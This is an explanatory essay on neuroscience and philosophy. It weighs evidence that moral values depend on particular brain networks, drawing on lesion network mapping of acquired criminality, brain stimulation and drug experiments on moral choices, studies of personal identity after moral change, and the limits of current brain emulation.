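The method's developers say they already knew about the overlap and had ways to deal with it. The neurologist Michael Fox, who also worked on the crime study, and the psychiatrist Shan Siddiqi replied in February 2026 with *The methodological foundations of lesion network mapping remain sound*. Askham (2026) reports in *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that their defence depends largely on specificity tests, which compare the lesions behind one symptom with lesions behind others. Siddiqi said van den Heuvel's team had not applied such tests, and that his own reanalysis of real data supported the method. Van den Heuvel replied that further testing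 can't overcome the basic problem that every map comes from a single connection table.

In such a test, subtracting the first row of the table from the map of the invented patients who began to steal leaves +0.06 at A, −0.02 at B and −0.10 at C. The hub has almost disappeared, so the subtraction works, and the remaining differences are there because these patients had more damage at A and less at C. Van den Heuvel and colleagues' objection is therefore too strong if it means that a comparison can never recover anything. But the differences are small, and a single patient can change them. If one of the ten had been injured at C instead of A, they would have been close to zero (−0.03, −0.04 and −0.01). When van den Heuvel and colleagues analysed real maps, 70 of the 78 with available lesion data did not differ significantly from maps made with random lesions.

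Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, got more encouraging results from a stricter test. They moved each patient's lesion to random places 10,000 times, keeping its size and shape and roughly the same overlap between patients, and looked for places where the real lesions had more connections in common than the random ones did. This test is harder for a hub to pass, because random lesions are often connected to it too. Networks for visual problems, amnesia and stuttering passed and were in plausible places. The network for visual problems, for example, was mainly in the visual cortex. No network passed for migraine, for a mixture of lesions from ten conditions or for artificial lesions. This is good evidence that the method can find real networks and that some published ones are spurious, although crime was not among the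 ten conditions.

Even a genuine network may be of limited use for predicting the effects of an injury. *A novel stroke lesion network mapping approach* tested the method on 123 people two weeks after a first stroke and found that it predicted their problems poorly. An improved version gave more precise maps but did not predict the problems better.

### Is the crime network real?

Darby and colleagues' crime network centres on the orbitofrontal cortex and the anterior temporal lobes. The pattern that turns up for everything in van den Heuvel and colleagues' analysis centres instead on the insula, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain, and the anterior cingulate cortex, on the brain's inner surface. The crime network therefore probably doesn't just reflect the brain's hubs.

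The crime network may instead be like the last row of the table. Most of the 17 lesions were in the temporal lobes or the orbitofrontal and neighbouring frontal areas. Van den Heuvel and colleagues found that clustered lesions produce a map of the network in which they lie, so a map centred on those areas is roughly what one would expect. The comparison with 63 other lesions doesn't settle the matter, because lesions that cause hallucinations, one of the four comparison syndromes, may tend to be elsewhere in the brain. The second group of 23 cases adds less than it seems to, because the researchers looked up its connections in the same 1,000 healthy people, so a biased method could produce the same error in both groups.

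The link to moral decisions has a similar problem. The areas active in moral tasks overlap with the default mode network, which includes the vmPFC. Lesions anywhere in that network will appear connected to "moral" areas, even in people who behave well.

*The origins of evil* (2022), another reanalysis of the 17 cases, gives a less clear result. It used experiments in which people performed tasks, rather than scans of people at rest, to find regions that tend to be active together with the lesion sites. It found a network that included the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex. But the maps for individual lesions overlapped by only 29.4 per cent at most, so the lesions may not all have disturbed the same system.

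### The right uncinate fasciculus

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by asking the simpler question of which nerve fibres the lesions cut. *White matter disconnection in acquired criminality* (Kletenik, Filley and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 people who had turned to crime after brain damage with 706 people whose lesions had caused other symptoms, such as memory loss or depression. It focused particularly on the right uncinate fasciculus, which links the anterior temporal lobe to the orbitofrontal cortex.

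Dolan (2025), in *Brain injuries linked to criminal behavior highlight importance of white matter tract*, describes three analyses. The researchers first checked how often the lesions crossed the right uncinate fasciculus, then did the same for 68 tracts in an atlas of the brain's wiring. Finally, they estimated which connections across the whole brain each lesion had probably broken. The right uncinate fasciculus had the strongest association with crime in all three analyses. In the crime group, 71 per cent of lesions crossed it, compared with 14 per cent in the other group.

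The difference is large, and the much bigger comparison group improves on the earlier study. However, Darby and Fox worked on both studies, and the number and description of the cases match, so this is probably another analysis of the same people. These published cases are also a selected sample, as an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out about the earlier study.

The percentages also correspond to very different numbers of people. Twelve of the 17 offenders (71 per cent) had damage to the tract, as did about 99 of the 706 people with other symptoms (14 per cent). Even in a sample that the researchers chose to include offenders, people with damage to the tract who had some other symptom outnumbered the offenders with such damage by about eight to one. Kletenik told Dolan that the finding is not specific to crime. Lesions that cause mania, false memories or the delusion that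 an impostor has replaced a relative also tend to involve the tract, though less strongly. In *Certain Brain Injuries May Be Linked to Violent Crime* (Filley, 2026), three of the researchers add that many people with this damage never commit violent crimes and that most criminals don't have it.

It is also hard to separate the effects of damage to the tract from the effects of damage to the regions it joins. Lesions in the orbitofrontal cortex or the anterior temporal lobe often extend into the fibres that enter them, so the patients' behaviour may have changed because of the lost cortex, the cut fibres or both. To show that the fibres matter on their own, researchers would need patients whose damage cut the tract but left both regions intact.

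### Which findings depend on the disputed step

The dispute is about using one standard table of connections to infer a shared network from scattered lesions. It affects some of the findings about crime much more than others.

| Finding | Evidence | Does it depend on the disputed step? |
|---|---|---|
| The 17 lesions are in several different regions | Tracings of the damage | No |
| All 17 are connected to one network | Connections in 1,000 healthy people at rest | Yes |
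| Another 23 cases give the same network | The same connections | Yes |
| The lesions are connected to areas for moral decisions and valuation | The same connections, combined with studies of people doing tasks | Yes |
| Crime lesions cross the right uncinate fasciculus more often than others do | Overlap between the damage and an atlas of tracts | No |
| The same tract stands out among all connections | A standard map of the brain's wiring | Not directly, but it also infers lost connections from a standard map |

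The finding about the tract is therefore the most secure. It supports the view that crime after brain injury often involves damage to the connections between regions as well as to the regions themselves. It gives much less support to the idea of a network for moral values, because the tract carries information used for many other purposes, and nobody measured the 17 people's values.

A better test for a moral network would compare people with very similar injuries and symptoms, only some of whom began to treat others badly. Cui and colleagues recommend such comparisons. They compared people unaware of their paralysis with people unaware of their blindness, and could separate what the two conditions shared from what was particular to each.

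*Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury patterns* (2026) comes closer to such a test for crime. It identifies 47 aggressive patients whose lesions were connected to the vmPFC. Reports mentioned criminal behaviour in 25 of them but not in the other 22. The study concludes that aggression and crime involve overlapping but distinct networks. That conclusion also depends on lesion network mapping. In addition, whether an aggressive patient gets a criminal record may depend on who was nearby and whether anyone called the police.

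## Can drugs or brain stimulation change moral choices and nothing else?

Hardly anyone takes a test of moral judgment before a brain injury, and by the time researchers meet the patient, the brain has often had months or years to adapt. Temporary interventions avoid both problems. Researchers can disrupt a small area of a healthy person's brain for a few minutes, or give the person one dose of a drug, and compare the person's answers with and without the intervention. Many experiments compare separate groups instead, but they assign people to the groups at random, which researchers can't do with brain injuries or tumours.

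Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) induces weak currents in the cortex with a magnetic coil held against the head, and these currents can disrupt normal activity there. Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp, making the neurons beneath them slightly more or less likely to fire. Neither method is very precise, and *Breakdown of intention-based outcome evaluation after transient right temporoparietal junction deactivation* acknowledges that tDCS may also indirectly affect regions other than its target.

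### Magnets and intentions

If a man lets his girlfriend walk across a bridge that he knows is unsafe, and she gets across unharmed, most people still blame him because of what he knew. Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010), in *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial stimulation*, asked 8 volunteers in one experiment and 12 in another to judge stories like this after or during transcranial magnetic stimulation of the right temporoparietal junction, an area that helps people work out what others are thinking. The volunteers rated failed attempts to harm someone as more permissible than they did with stimulation of a different area.

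The change was modest. Rebecca Saxe, who led the research, told MIT News in *Moral judgments can be altered ... by magnets* that the stimulation biases people's judgments without completely reversing them. The volunteers seem to have kept the same objection to harm but given less weight to one of the facts they needed to apply it. If they had cared less about the girlfriend, they should also have become more lenient about successful attempts to hurt people, but the effect showed up mainly in failed ones.

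The results of later experiments partly agree. Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, note that stimulating this area sometimes changes judgments of failed attempts and sometimes changes judgments of accidents. Both kinds of judgment depend on what the person meant to do, so the area may well matter for judging intentions, even though the exact effect of stimulation is unpredictable.

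Soutschek and Mattes, in *Causal role of temporo-parietal junction for social behavior* (2025), pooled 94 papers on stimulation of the left or right temporo-parietal junction. The average effect on moral judgment was 0.35 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who had the stimulation would score further in the expected direction than a random person who hadn't about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if stimulation had no effect. They found no sign that missing studies had inflated the results for moral judgment and related behaviour. But stimulation had effects at least as large on seeing an object from someone else's viewpoint (0.39) and on resisting the urge to copy another person's movements (0.45). So stimulating this area probably does affect moral judgment, but it also affects abilities that have nothing specifically to do with morality.

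### Unfair offers, threats and dice

Other researchers have tried to change what people do. In the Ultimatum Game, people can reject an unfair offer only by giving up their own share. Scans had shown more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, when people received such offers. Knoch, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2006), in *Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex*, reasoned that disrupting this area would make people reject more unfair offers if it had been holding back an urge to reject them, and accept more if it had been holding back a temptation to take the money.

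Researchers applied transcranial magnetic stimulation for 15 minutes to the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of 19 people and the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of 17, and gave 16 others a sham treatment. Everyone then responded to 20 offers of a share of 20 Swiss francs. When another person offered only 4 francs, the sham group accepted 9.3 per cent of the time, the left group 14.7 per cent and the right group 44.7 per cent. All three groups rated the offer as about equally unfair. When a computer had chosen the offer at random, so that there was nobody to punish, the groups' acceptance rates didn't differ significantly.

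Knoch and colleagues concluded that people with a disrupted right DLPFC were less able to resist a selfish temptation. "Selfish" seems an odd word, because accepting 4 francs leaves the other player with 16, while rejecting them leaves both with nothing. The people who accepted gave up a chance to punish the other player, which isn't obviously a moral failing.

Ruff, Ugazio and Fehr (2013), in *Changing social norm compliance with noninvasive brain stimulation*, applied transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) to the right lateral prefrontal cortex while people decided how much money to share with another person. Sometimes the other person could punish them for sharing too little. Stimulation that made the area more excitable led people to share more under this threat but less without it, and stimulation that made it less excitable did the reverse. Neither kind changed how much people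 thought fairness required them to share. If making the area more excitable had made people care more about fairness, they should have shared more in both situations.

Honesty is more clearly a moral matter. Maréchal, Cohn and colleagues (2017), in *Increasing honesty in humans with noninvasive brain stimulation*, had 145 people roll dice in private and report the results, some of which earned them money. Researchers can't tell from one report whether someone lied, but they can estimate how much a group cheated. If half of all rolls should win and people report winning 70 per cent of the time, they have misreported about two in every five losing rolls. Stimulation meant to excite the right DLPFC cut cheating by more than half. It did not change the number of people who cheated at every opportunity, who made up about 8 per cent of participants according to the University of Zürich.

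### Saying one thing and doing another

In all these prefrontal experiments, people's conduct changed but their stated views of right and wrong apparently didn't. Others have reported the same pattern. In an experiment described in Neuroscience News' *Punishment Decisions Enabled by Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, disrupting the DLPFC made people punish wrongdoers less without blaming them less. In *Brain stimulation reveals distinct motives underlying reciprocal punishment and reward*, stimulation changed how people rewarded and punished one another but not how fair they thought each division of money was. Ernst Fehr, who worked on both the 2006 and 2013 experiments, told Medical Xpress that knowing right from wrong may not be enough to make people obey social norms (*Brain stimulation affects compliance with social norms*, 2013).

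This resembles Roskies's account of patients with vmPFC damage, in which people keep their moral beliefs but are no longer moved by them. But people lose no money by calling an offer unfair, and 4 francs out of 20 is so plainly unfair that they could give the usual rating without much thought. The ratings in Knoch and colleagues' experiment may also have looked normal because the effect of the TMS was wearing off. People rated the offers only after playing all 20 rounds, and the effects of this kind of TMS outlast the stimulation by about half its duration, which would have been seven or eight minutes.

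A more serious doubt is whether the changes in conduct were real. *Is the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex causally implicated in prosocial behaviour?* combines 81 results from 37 studies of the right DLPFC. Taken at face value, the results support Knoch and colleagues, since people became more selfish when stimulation inhibited the area and less selfish when stimulation excited it. But the analysis also found strong evidence of publication bias, which arises when experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published. After correcting for this, the evidence favoured no average effect by about four to one. The corrected estimates were also close to zero for reciprocity, the kind of behaviour Knoch and colleagues studied.

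Individual experiments also conflict. In a 46-person experiment at HSE University, suppressing the DLPFC with TMS made participants more generous, according to Neuroscience News' *Cortex Suppression Resolves Motivation Conflict in Favor of Prosociality*. The honesty result comes from larger groups and is harder to dismiss, but it needs independent replication. *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* (2020) describes the few earlier tDCS studies of prefrontal regions and deception as contradictory, with negligible effects. In some deception experiments, researchers tell volunteers when to lie, which is a different test from tempting them to lie.

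There is even less evidence that stimulation can create concern for others in people who lack it. *On the possibility to modulate psychopathic traits via non-invasive brain stimulation* (Camara, Sergiou and colleagues, 2026) pooled 64 studies and found small to moderate increases in empathy, guilt and helpfulness. But over 90 per cent of the studies used healthy volunteers, and the only one with psychopathic participants found no effect.

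### The price of a shock

Drugs can show whether a change in brain chemistry alters moral choices, but not where in the brain the effect occurs, because they reach the whole brain. In 2010 Molly Crockett and others gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that prolongs the action of serotonin. The volunteers became more likely to say that it was wrong to harm one person directly to save several. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game, which Crockett's team took as reluctance to hurt the other player financially. Knoch and colleagues had seen the same change in behaviour after transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), but attributed it to a loss of control over selfish impulses. Acceptance rates alone can't show which explanation is right, or whether each is right about its own experiment.

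Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, used the choices between money and electric shocks that Phan and colleagues later gave to people with dementia. This time the shocks were real. Each volunteer made 172 choices about shocks to themselves or to an anonymous stranger, knowing that the researchers would carry out one of them at the end. In one study, 43 people took citalopram and 46 took a placebo. These are the average prices they put on one shock:

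| Who gets the shock | Placebo | Citalopram | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The volunteer | 35p | 60p | 71% |
| A stranger | 44p | 73p | 66% |

Over the whole experiment, people on citalopram chose about 35 fewer shocks for the stranger and 30 fewer for themselves. That is a large effect for a single dose, but the drug changed people's choices about their own pain about as much as their moral choices. The difference between Phan and colleagues' two groups of patients was also about the same for both recipients.

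As in that study, the volunteers may have cared less about the money rather than more about the shocks. The stranger's price would go from 44p to 73p if each shock mattered about 66 per cent more to the volunteer or each penny about 40 per cent less. Either change would raise both prices by the same proportion, which is roughly what happened. Crockett and colleagues favour the view that serotonin affects how people weigh unpleasant outcomes against pleasant ones in general.

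In a second study, 43 people took levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, and 43 took a placebo. People on the placebo wanted more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves. On levodopa this difference disappeared, and people chose about ten more shocks for the stranger over the whole experiment. This is weak evidence that levodopa changes concern for others specifically. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), and levodopa didn't significantly change the amount people wanted for shocking themselves or the amount they wanted for shocking the stranger when each was considered separately.

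Even if the effect is real, it may have little to do with how much people care. People may demand more money to shock a stranger because they don't know how much it will hurt and are being cautious. They also normally take longer over such choices, and levodopa reduced this delay. Crockett and colleagues suggest that the drug may make people less uncertain about what the other person will feel. If so, people could care as much as before but be less cautious.

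### What else changed

An effect can seem purely moral because nobody measured anything else. The following table lists the main checks in these experiments.

| Intervention | Moral choice affected | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| TMS, right TPJ (Young and colleagues) | Judging failed attempts at harm | In other studies, TPJ stimulation also changed perspective-taking and imitation |
| TMS, right DLPFC (Knoch and colleagues) | Accepting unfair offers | Impulsivity was similar across groups, but on a questionnaire ten days later |
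| tDCS, right lateral prefrontal cortex (Ruff and colleagues) | Sharing money | The punishment people expected did not change |
| tDCS, right DLPFC (Maréchal and colleagues) | Cheating for one's own gain | Impulsivity, risk-taking and mood did not explain the effect |
| Citalopram (Crockett and colleagues) | Shocking a stranger | Shocks to oneself changed equally; pain threshold did not change |
| Levodopa (Crockett and colleagues) | Treating a stranger better than oneself | Pain threshold and mood did not change |

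Knoch and colleagues gave their questionnaire ten days later, so it can show that the groups were alike in temperament but can't rule out that the stimulation changed impulsivity at the time. The drugs also affect behaviour that involves nobody else. *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning* reports that a single dose of either drug altered how healthy volunteers learned when to act and when to hold back to gain rewards or avoid punishments.

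The honesty experiment offers the best evidence of a selective effect, but Maréchal and colleagues' follow-up with 156 people suggests that the stimulation didn't make anyone value honesty more. It reduced cheating only when participants themselves stood to gain. If they had come to value honesty more, they should also have cheated less for someone else's benefit. The stimulation may instead have helped people act on the honesty they already had when money tempted them. This would also explain why it didn't affect people who cheated every time, if they felt no conflict between honesty and money.

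Researchers could test whether the stimulation improves only honesty by giving it to dieters and offering them cake. If the dieters resisted the cake more often than they did without stimulation, the stimulation would have strengthened self-control in general.

### Gambling on dopamine drugs

Some people with Parkinson's disease undergo a much longer-lasting and more damaging change. The disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, so many patients take dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors. Some of these patients then begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, even if they never had before.

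In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported that 13.6 per cent of 3,090 Parkinson's patients in the United States and Canada had at least one of four problems: problem gambling, compulsive sexual behaviour, compulsive buying or binge eating. Five per cent had a gambling problem and 3.5 per cent had compulsive sexual behaviour. Among patients taking a dopamine agonist, 17.1 per cent had at least one of the four problems, compared with 6.9 per cent of the others. More patients are affected over time. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues followed patients in France and estimated in 2018 that about 46 per cent develop such a problem within five years.

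The behaviour usually subsides when patients reduce the drug. In 2008 Eugenia Mamikonyan and colleagues described 12 patients who had stopped taking an agonist or greatly cut the dose. All 12 said they had improved, and 10 no longer met the criteria for a disorder. The study had no comparison group, but people who take agonists for restless legs syndrome can develop the same problems, so Parkinson's disease can't be the only cause.

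These patients may do serious wrong. A man who has never gambled may lose his family's savings and lie to his wife about it for months. But the drug also makes people binge on food. It has probably made rewards so attractive that his concern for his family no longer stops him, rather than removing a specifically moral value. His lying fits this explanation, because he wouldn't need to hide the losses if he thought they didn't matter to her. He might also lie just to avoid an argument, though.

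He doesn't have to relearn how to treat people when the dose comes down, which is further evidence that the drug didn't erase what he had learned. His recovery doesn't rule out that the drug dulled his concern for others while he was gambling, as well as making gambling more attractive. Doctors could test this by offering patients money to accept electric shocks, either for themselves or for a stranger, before and after reducing the dose. If the drug had only increased the appeal of money and left concern for others the same, patients should accept more shocks on the full dose than on the reduced dose, for themselves as well as for the stranger.

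## Does losing moral values make someone a different person?

A woman whose husband has gambled away their savings while taking a Parkinson's drug may say that he isn't himself. Gage's friends said much the same about him. Families often talk this way when someone's character changes, but philosophers have more often explained what makes someone the same person over time by memory than by character.

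### Locke's prince and Parfit's nobleman

In the 1690s John Locke imagined that the soul of a prince entered the body of a cobbler, carrying the prince's awareness of his past life. Locke thought everyone would see that the resulting person was the prince, answerable only for what the prince had done. On the usual reading of Locke, someone today is the same person as someone in the past if they remember that person's experiences as their own. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) explain that this view is appealing partly because memories of one's own life seem to make up a continuous stream of consciousness, and no two people have the same ones.

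Taken strictly, this view implies that K.C., who couldn't relive any event from before his accident, was a new person after it. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid raised another problem with the case of a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard, captures an enemy flag as a young officer, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, but the general remembers capturing the flag and not the flogging. Locke would have to say that the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general isn't the boy.

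Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) allows overlapping chains of memories to link people to their past selves, so the general can be connected to the boy through the officer. According to *The moral self and moral duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020), Parfit thought that attitudes, preferences and personality also connect people to their past selves, and that these connections come in degrees. Someone who lost all moral values would therefore lose some connections to the past and keep many others.

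In one of Parfit's examples, a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants. Only his wife's consent can revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. Parfit thought the wife might reasonably feel bound by her promise to the young man she had married, whatever her husband now wanted, but he didn't claim that the older man would literally be someone else.

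### Imagined injuries

Strohminger and Nichols (2014) proposed in *The essential moral self* that ordinary people treat moral traits as the most important part of who someone is. This is a claim about how people think, so it could be true even if Locke or Parfit is right about what identity consists in.

In one of five experiments, 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant who receives replacement brain tissue after a car accident. Each participant read about one outcome and rated from 1 to 7 how much they disagreed that the patient was still Jim, with 4 as neutral. The average was 2.3 if Jim hadn't changed, 3.7 if he had lost his memories and 4.8 if he had lost his moral conscience. Moral traits also had the largest effect in the other four experiments, which were about mind-altering pills, wandering souls, reincarnation and an old friend who had changed with age. Some memories mattered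 much more than others. In the pill experiment, people thought losing cherished memories of time with one's parents would change a person by 53 per cent on average, compared with 22 per cent for memories of commuting.

When Jim lost his conscience, he lost both his ability to judge right from wrong and his concern for people who suffer, so the experiment can't show which loss mattered more. In the story, he otherwise thought and acted as before. Participants had to accept this premise, so their answers aren't evidence that a conscience can vanish on its own.

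Moral traits may also be less special than this ranking suggests. *The Aesthetic Self* describes experiments in which a change of taste in music or art had a similar effect on perceived identity. Each participant considered only one change, which may have helped them imagine it vividly. But the researchers first asked how important that subject was to them, which may have made the change seem more significant.

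### What 248 relatives and friends reported

Real illnesses provide a better test than stories about brain transplants. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) posted notices in online support groups for the families and friends of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). ALS mainly destroys control of the muscles, so it served as a comparison for the two dementias.

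The 248 people who completed the survey described 76 patients with frontotemporal dementia, 114 with Alzheimer's and 58 with ALS. Three-quarters described a spouse or partner, and 79 per cent saw the patient every day. On average, they had first noticed symptoms eight years earlier.

They rated the severity of symptoms such as memory loss, language problems and depression, and how much the patient had changed on a long list of traits. The main analysis used the 15 traits most closely related to morality, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, and the 15 least related to it, such as humour, creativity and energy. Four questions then measured whether the patient still seemed like the same person, and a fifth measured disability. These are the average answers:

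| Question | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still know who the patient is? (1 to 5) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| How deep are the changes? (0 to 100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| How much has the illness impaired daily life? (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

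Patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed the most changed, although they were no more disabled than the others. The difference between the two dementias was moderate, and even in frontotemporal dementia, respondents typically said the patient was partly the same person underneath.

The researchers then estimated how strongly each kind of change predicted perceived identity change, holding the others constant. For moral traits the coefficient (β) was 0.73, so if two patients differed by one standard deviation in moral change but were otherwise alike, the model would predict a difference of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. Language loss was a weaker predictor (β = 0.15). In the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*, Strohminger suggested that it has an effect because people use language to show others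 what is in their minds, so a person who loses it may seem to have vanished. Memory loss (β = −0.03), depression and changes in non-moral traits had no measurable effect.

The memory result is less secure than it looks. The main model used 15 ratings to measure moral change but only one to measure memory loss, and a single rating is usually noisier, which tends to hide an effect. When the researchers analysed the Alzheimer's patients separately, they combined five memory ratings, and the memory coefficient rose to 0.28, compared with 0.52 for moral traits. This still wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.097), but with only 114 patients the study could easily have missed a modest effect. However, *Are spousal carers’ perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced by the symptoms of dementia?* reports that the severity of memory problems was unrelated to whether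 carers felt their relationship had continued.

### How relatives' reports can mislead

The same person supplied both the moral ratings and the identity ratings. A wife who feels that she is living with a stranger may therefore rate her husband as less loyal and less grateful than she would have if they were still close. Strohminger and Nichols checked whether a worsening relationship might explain the loss of perceived identity. The data better fitted a model in which the loss of perceived identity made the relationship worse. But each person answered only once, so the survey can't show which change came first.

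The moral ratings may also reflect some effects of memory loss. A man who forgets his promises can easily seem less trustworthy and less dutiful. If this makes him seem like a different person, the model will count that as an effect of moral change.

Families who join support groups may be having a harder time than other families, and 21 per cent of the people who started the survey didn't finish it. Nobody examined the patients or asked them for their own views. Strohminger and Nichols had suggested in 2014 that memory loss might feel more disorienting to the person who has it than it looks to their friends, although people with severe amnesia can still know what they are like.

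### Changed, or someone else?

The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued in *Nothing Personal* (2018) that many such experiments confuse being similar with being the same individual. Identical twins may be alike in every way, but they are two people. A kind man who turns cruel is very unlike his old self, but he has the same birthday and still owes any taxes he owed before. When relatives say that he isn't the same person, they may just mean that he has changed a great deal.

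An experiment in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (Tobia, 2015) suggests that the direction of a moral change matters as well as its size. Tobia asked 140 people to read one of two stories about Gage. In one, a kind man becomes cruel after the accident, and in the other a cruel man becomes kind. Participants then chose a number from 1 (Phineas had changed but was the same person) to 7 (the original Phineas no longer existed). The average was 3.26 when he became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind. Tobia found a similar difference with Parfit's nobleman, who seemed less like the same person when he lost his socialist ideals than when he acquired them.

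In *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018) argued against Starmans and Bloom that similarity alone can't explain why the direction of a moral change matters, since a change from kindness to cruelty is as large as the reverse. They concluded that people see moral goodness as a person's essence and think that someone who loses it is no longer there. Starmans and Bloom replied in *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?* that people can regard kindness as the most important thing about someone without believing that the person would cease to exist if they lost it. They compared talk of Gage being "no longer Gage" to the remark "I'm just not myself today".

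Both of Tobia's averages were on the "same person" side of the scale, which favours Starmans and Bloom. In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues found better evidence for this view. They repeated Tobia's experiment and also asked how many people the story described, apart from minor characters. The ratings again depended on the direction of change, but 92 per cent of participants counted one person when Phineas became cruel and 93 per cent when he became kind. When the researchers then used the story about Jim, 93 per cent still counted one person after he lost his conscience, though the researchers had excluded the few who counted three or more. People were again less willing to call him "still Jim" if he had lost his conscience than if he hadn't changed, but the difference between losing his conscience and losing his memories was no longer statistically significant.

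If people think that a loved one has gone, they should feel less duty towards whoever is left. Everett and colleagues tested this by asking 290 people to imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a loved one and a stranger, and that there was only enough medicine to save one patient. When the operation had also destroyed both patients' consciences, 23 per cent of participants said they would save neither, compared with 5 per cent when it had destroyed their memories and 7 per cent when it had done no psychological harm. This fits with people thinking that the loved one has gone, but they might also refuse to save a patient because he seems dangerous or no longer loves them. In a second experiment, about caring for one of the patients at home, losing a conscience didn't even reduce ratings of identity.

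In *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe offers a way to reconcile these results. He compares the cruel Phineas to a physics professor who runs experiments but ignores any evidence against her favourite theory. She is clearly a scientist in one sense, but people also say that ultimately she isn't one. Knobe asked 205 people whether they agreed that the man was clearly still Phineas in a sense, but ultimately not truly Phineas. Those who had read about the kind man turned cruel tended to agree (5.5 out of 7). This seems closer to how families talk. Urminsky and Bartels point out that someone can say "I lost my grandmother a long time ago" and "I visited my grandmother today" without feeling inconsistent.

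Knobe also cites an experiment about a woman who, before developing dementia, had signed instructions refusing resuscitation. Participants were no less willing to apply the instructions to her when she had lost good traits than when she had lost bad ones. If they had thought that losing her good traits made her literally someone else, they should have been less willing to apply instructions signed by the earlier woman.

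### The good person underneath

The usual explanation of Tobia's result is that people assume everyone has a "true self" that is morally good. A cruel man who becomes kind therefore seems to move closer to his true self, and a kind man who becomes cruel seems to move away from it. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, tested this assumption with 803 Americans by repeating two experiments from 2014. Participants again thought that changes for the better reflected a person's true self more than changes for the worse.

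People judged which changes were better by their own values. Liberals saw more of the true self in changes towards liberal values, and conservatives in changes towards conservative ones. A reader who dislikes socialism might therefore think that Parfit's nobleman showed his true self when he abandoned it. Knobe reports that people make similar judgments about things without minds. They are more inclined to say that a physics paper is no longer the same paper if its authors remove the good parts than if they remove the bad ones.

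How different someone seems is therefore a poor measure of how much their values have changed. Tobia's two versions of Phineas changed equally, but readers thought one had changed more deeply. If a man gives up a cruel prejudice, his sister, who never shared it, may find him more himself than ever, while friends who still hold it may feel he has become a stranger.

The 2015 survey is good evidence that families care a great deal about moral character when they decide whether they still recognise someone. It can't show where values are located in the brain, because nobody scanned the patients or tested what they still cared about. It also can't show that a disease can remove values alone. The researchers estimated the effect of moral change by comparing patients with different mixtures of symptoms, and they could have found the same effect even if every patient who lost moral values had also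 lost much else.

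## What would an incomplete brain emulation lose?

Nearly every patient described so far had a working brain before losing part of it. An emulation could start with parts missing, because its makers couldn't measure them or left them out to save computing power.

### How far emulation has got

The most complete working models are of very small animals. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 model of the fruit fly brain that UC Berkeley researchers based on a map of all its roughly 140,000 neurons. When they gave the model simulated sugar, activity spread through it much as it does in real flies. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company Eon Systems has since connected a model based on this work to a virtual body, which produced several kinds of behaviour. But the connections in the model never change, so the simulated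 fly can't form memories, as Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out.

Models of mammal brains are much less complete. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, but it covers only the cortex, the brain's outer layer. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. According to Asimov Press, they simulated five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed, which took about ten hours. They had to guess the wiring from a brain scan of one of the researchers, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the connections it should have.

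The main obstacle to emulating a person's brain may be measurement rather than computing power. The Brighter Side of News article *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a review led by Ruohan Zhang, which argues that a model of a particular person can be only as faithful as the measurements behind it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of the individual neurons in any animal's brain at once, and they expect this to remain extremely difficult in mammals. Anyone building a human emulation would therefore have to work out how most neurons behave from their shape and connections, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

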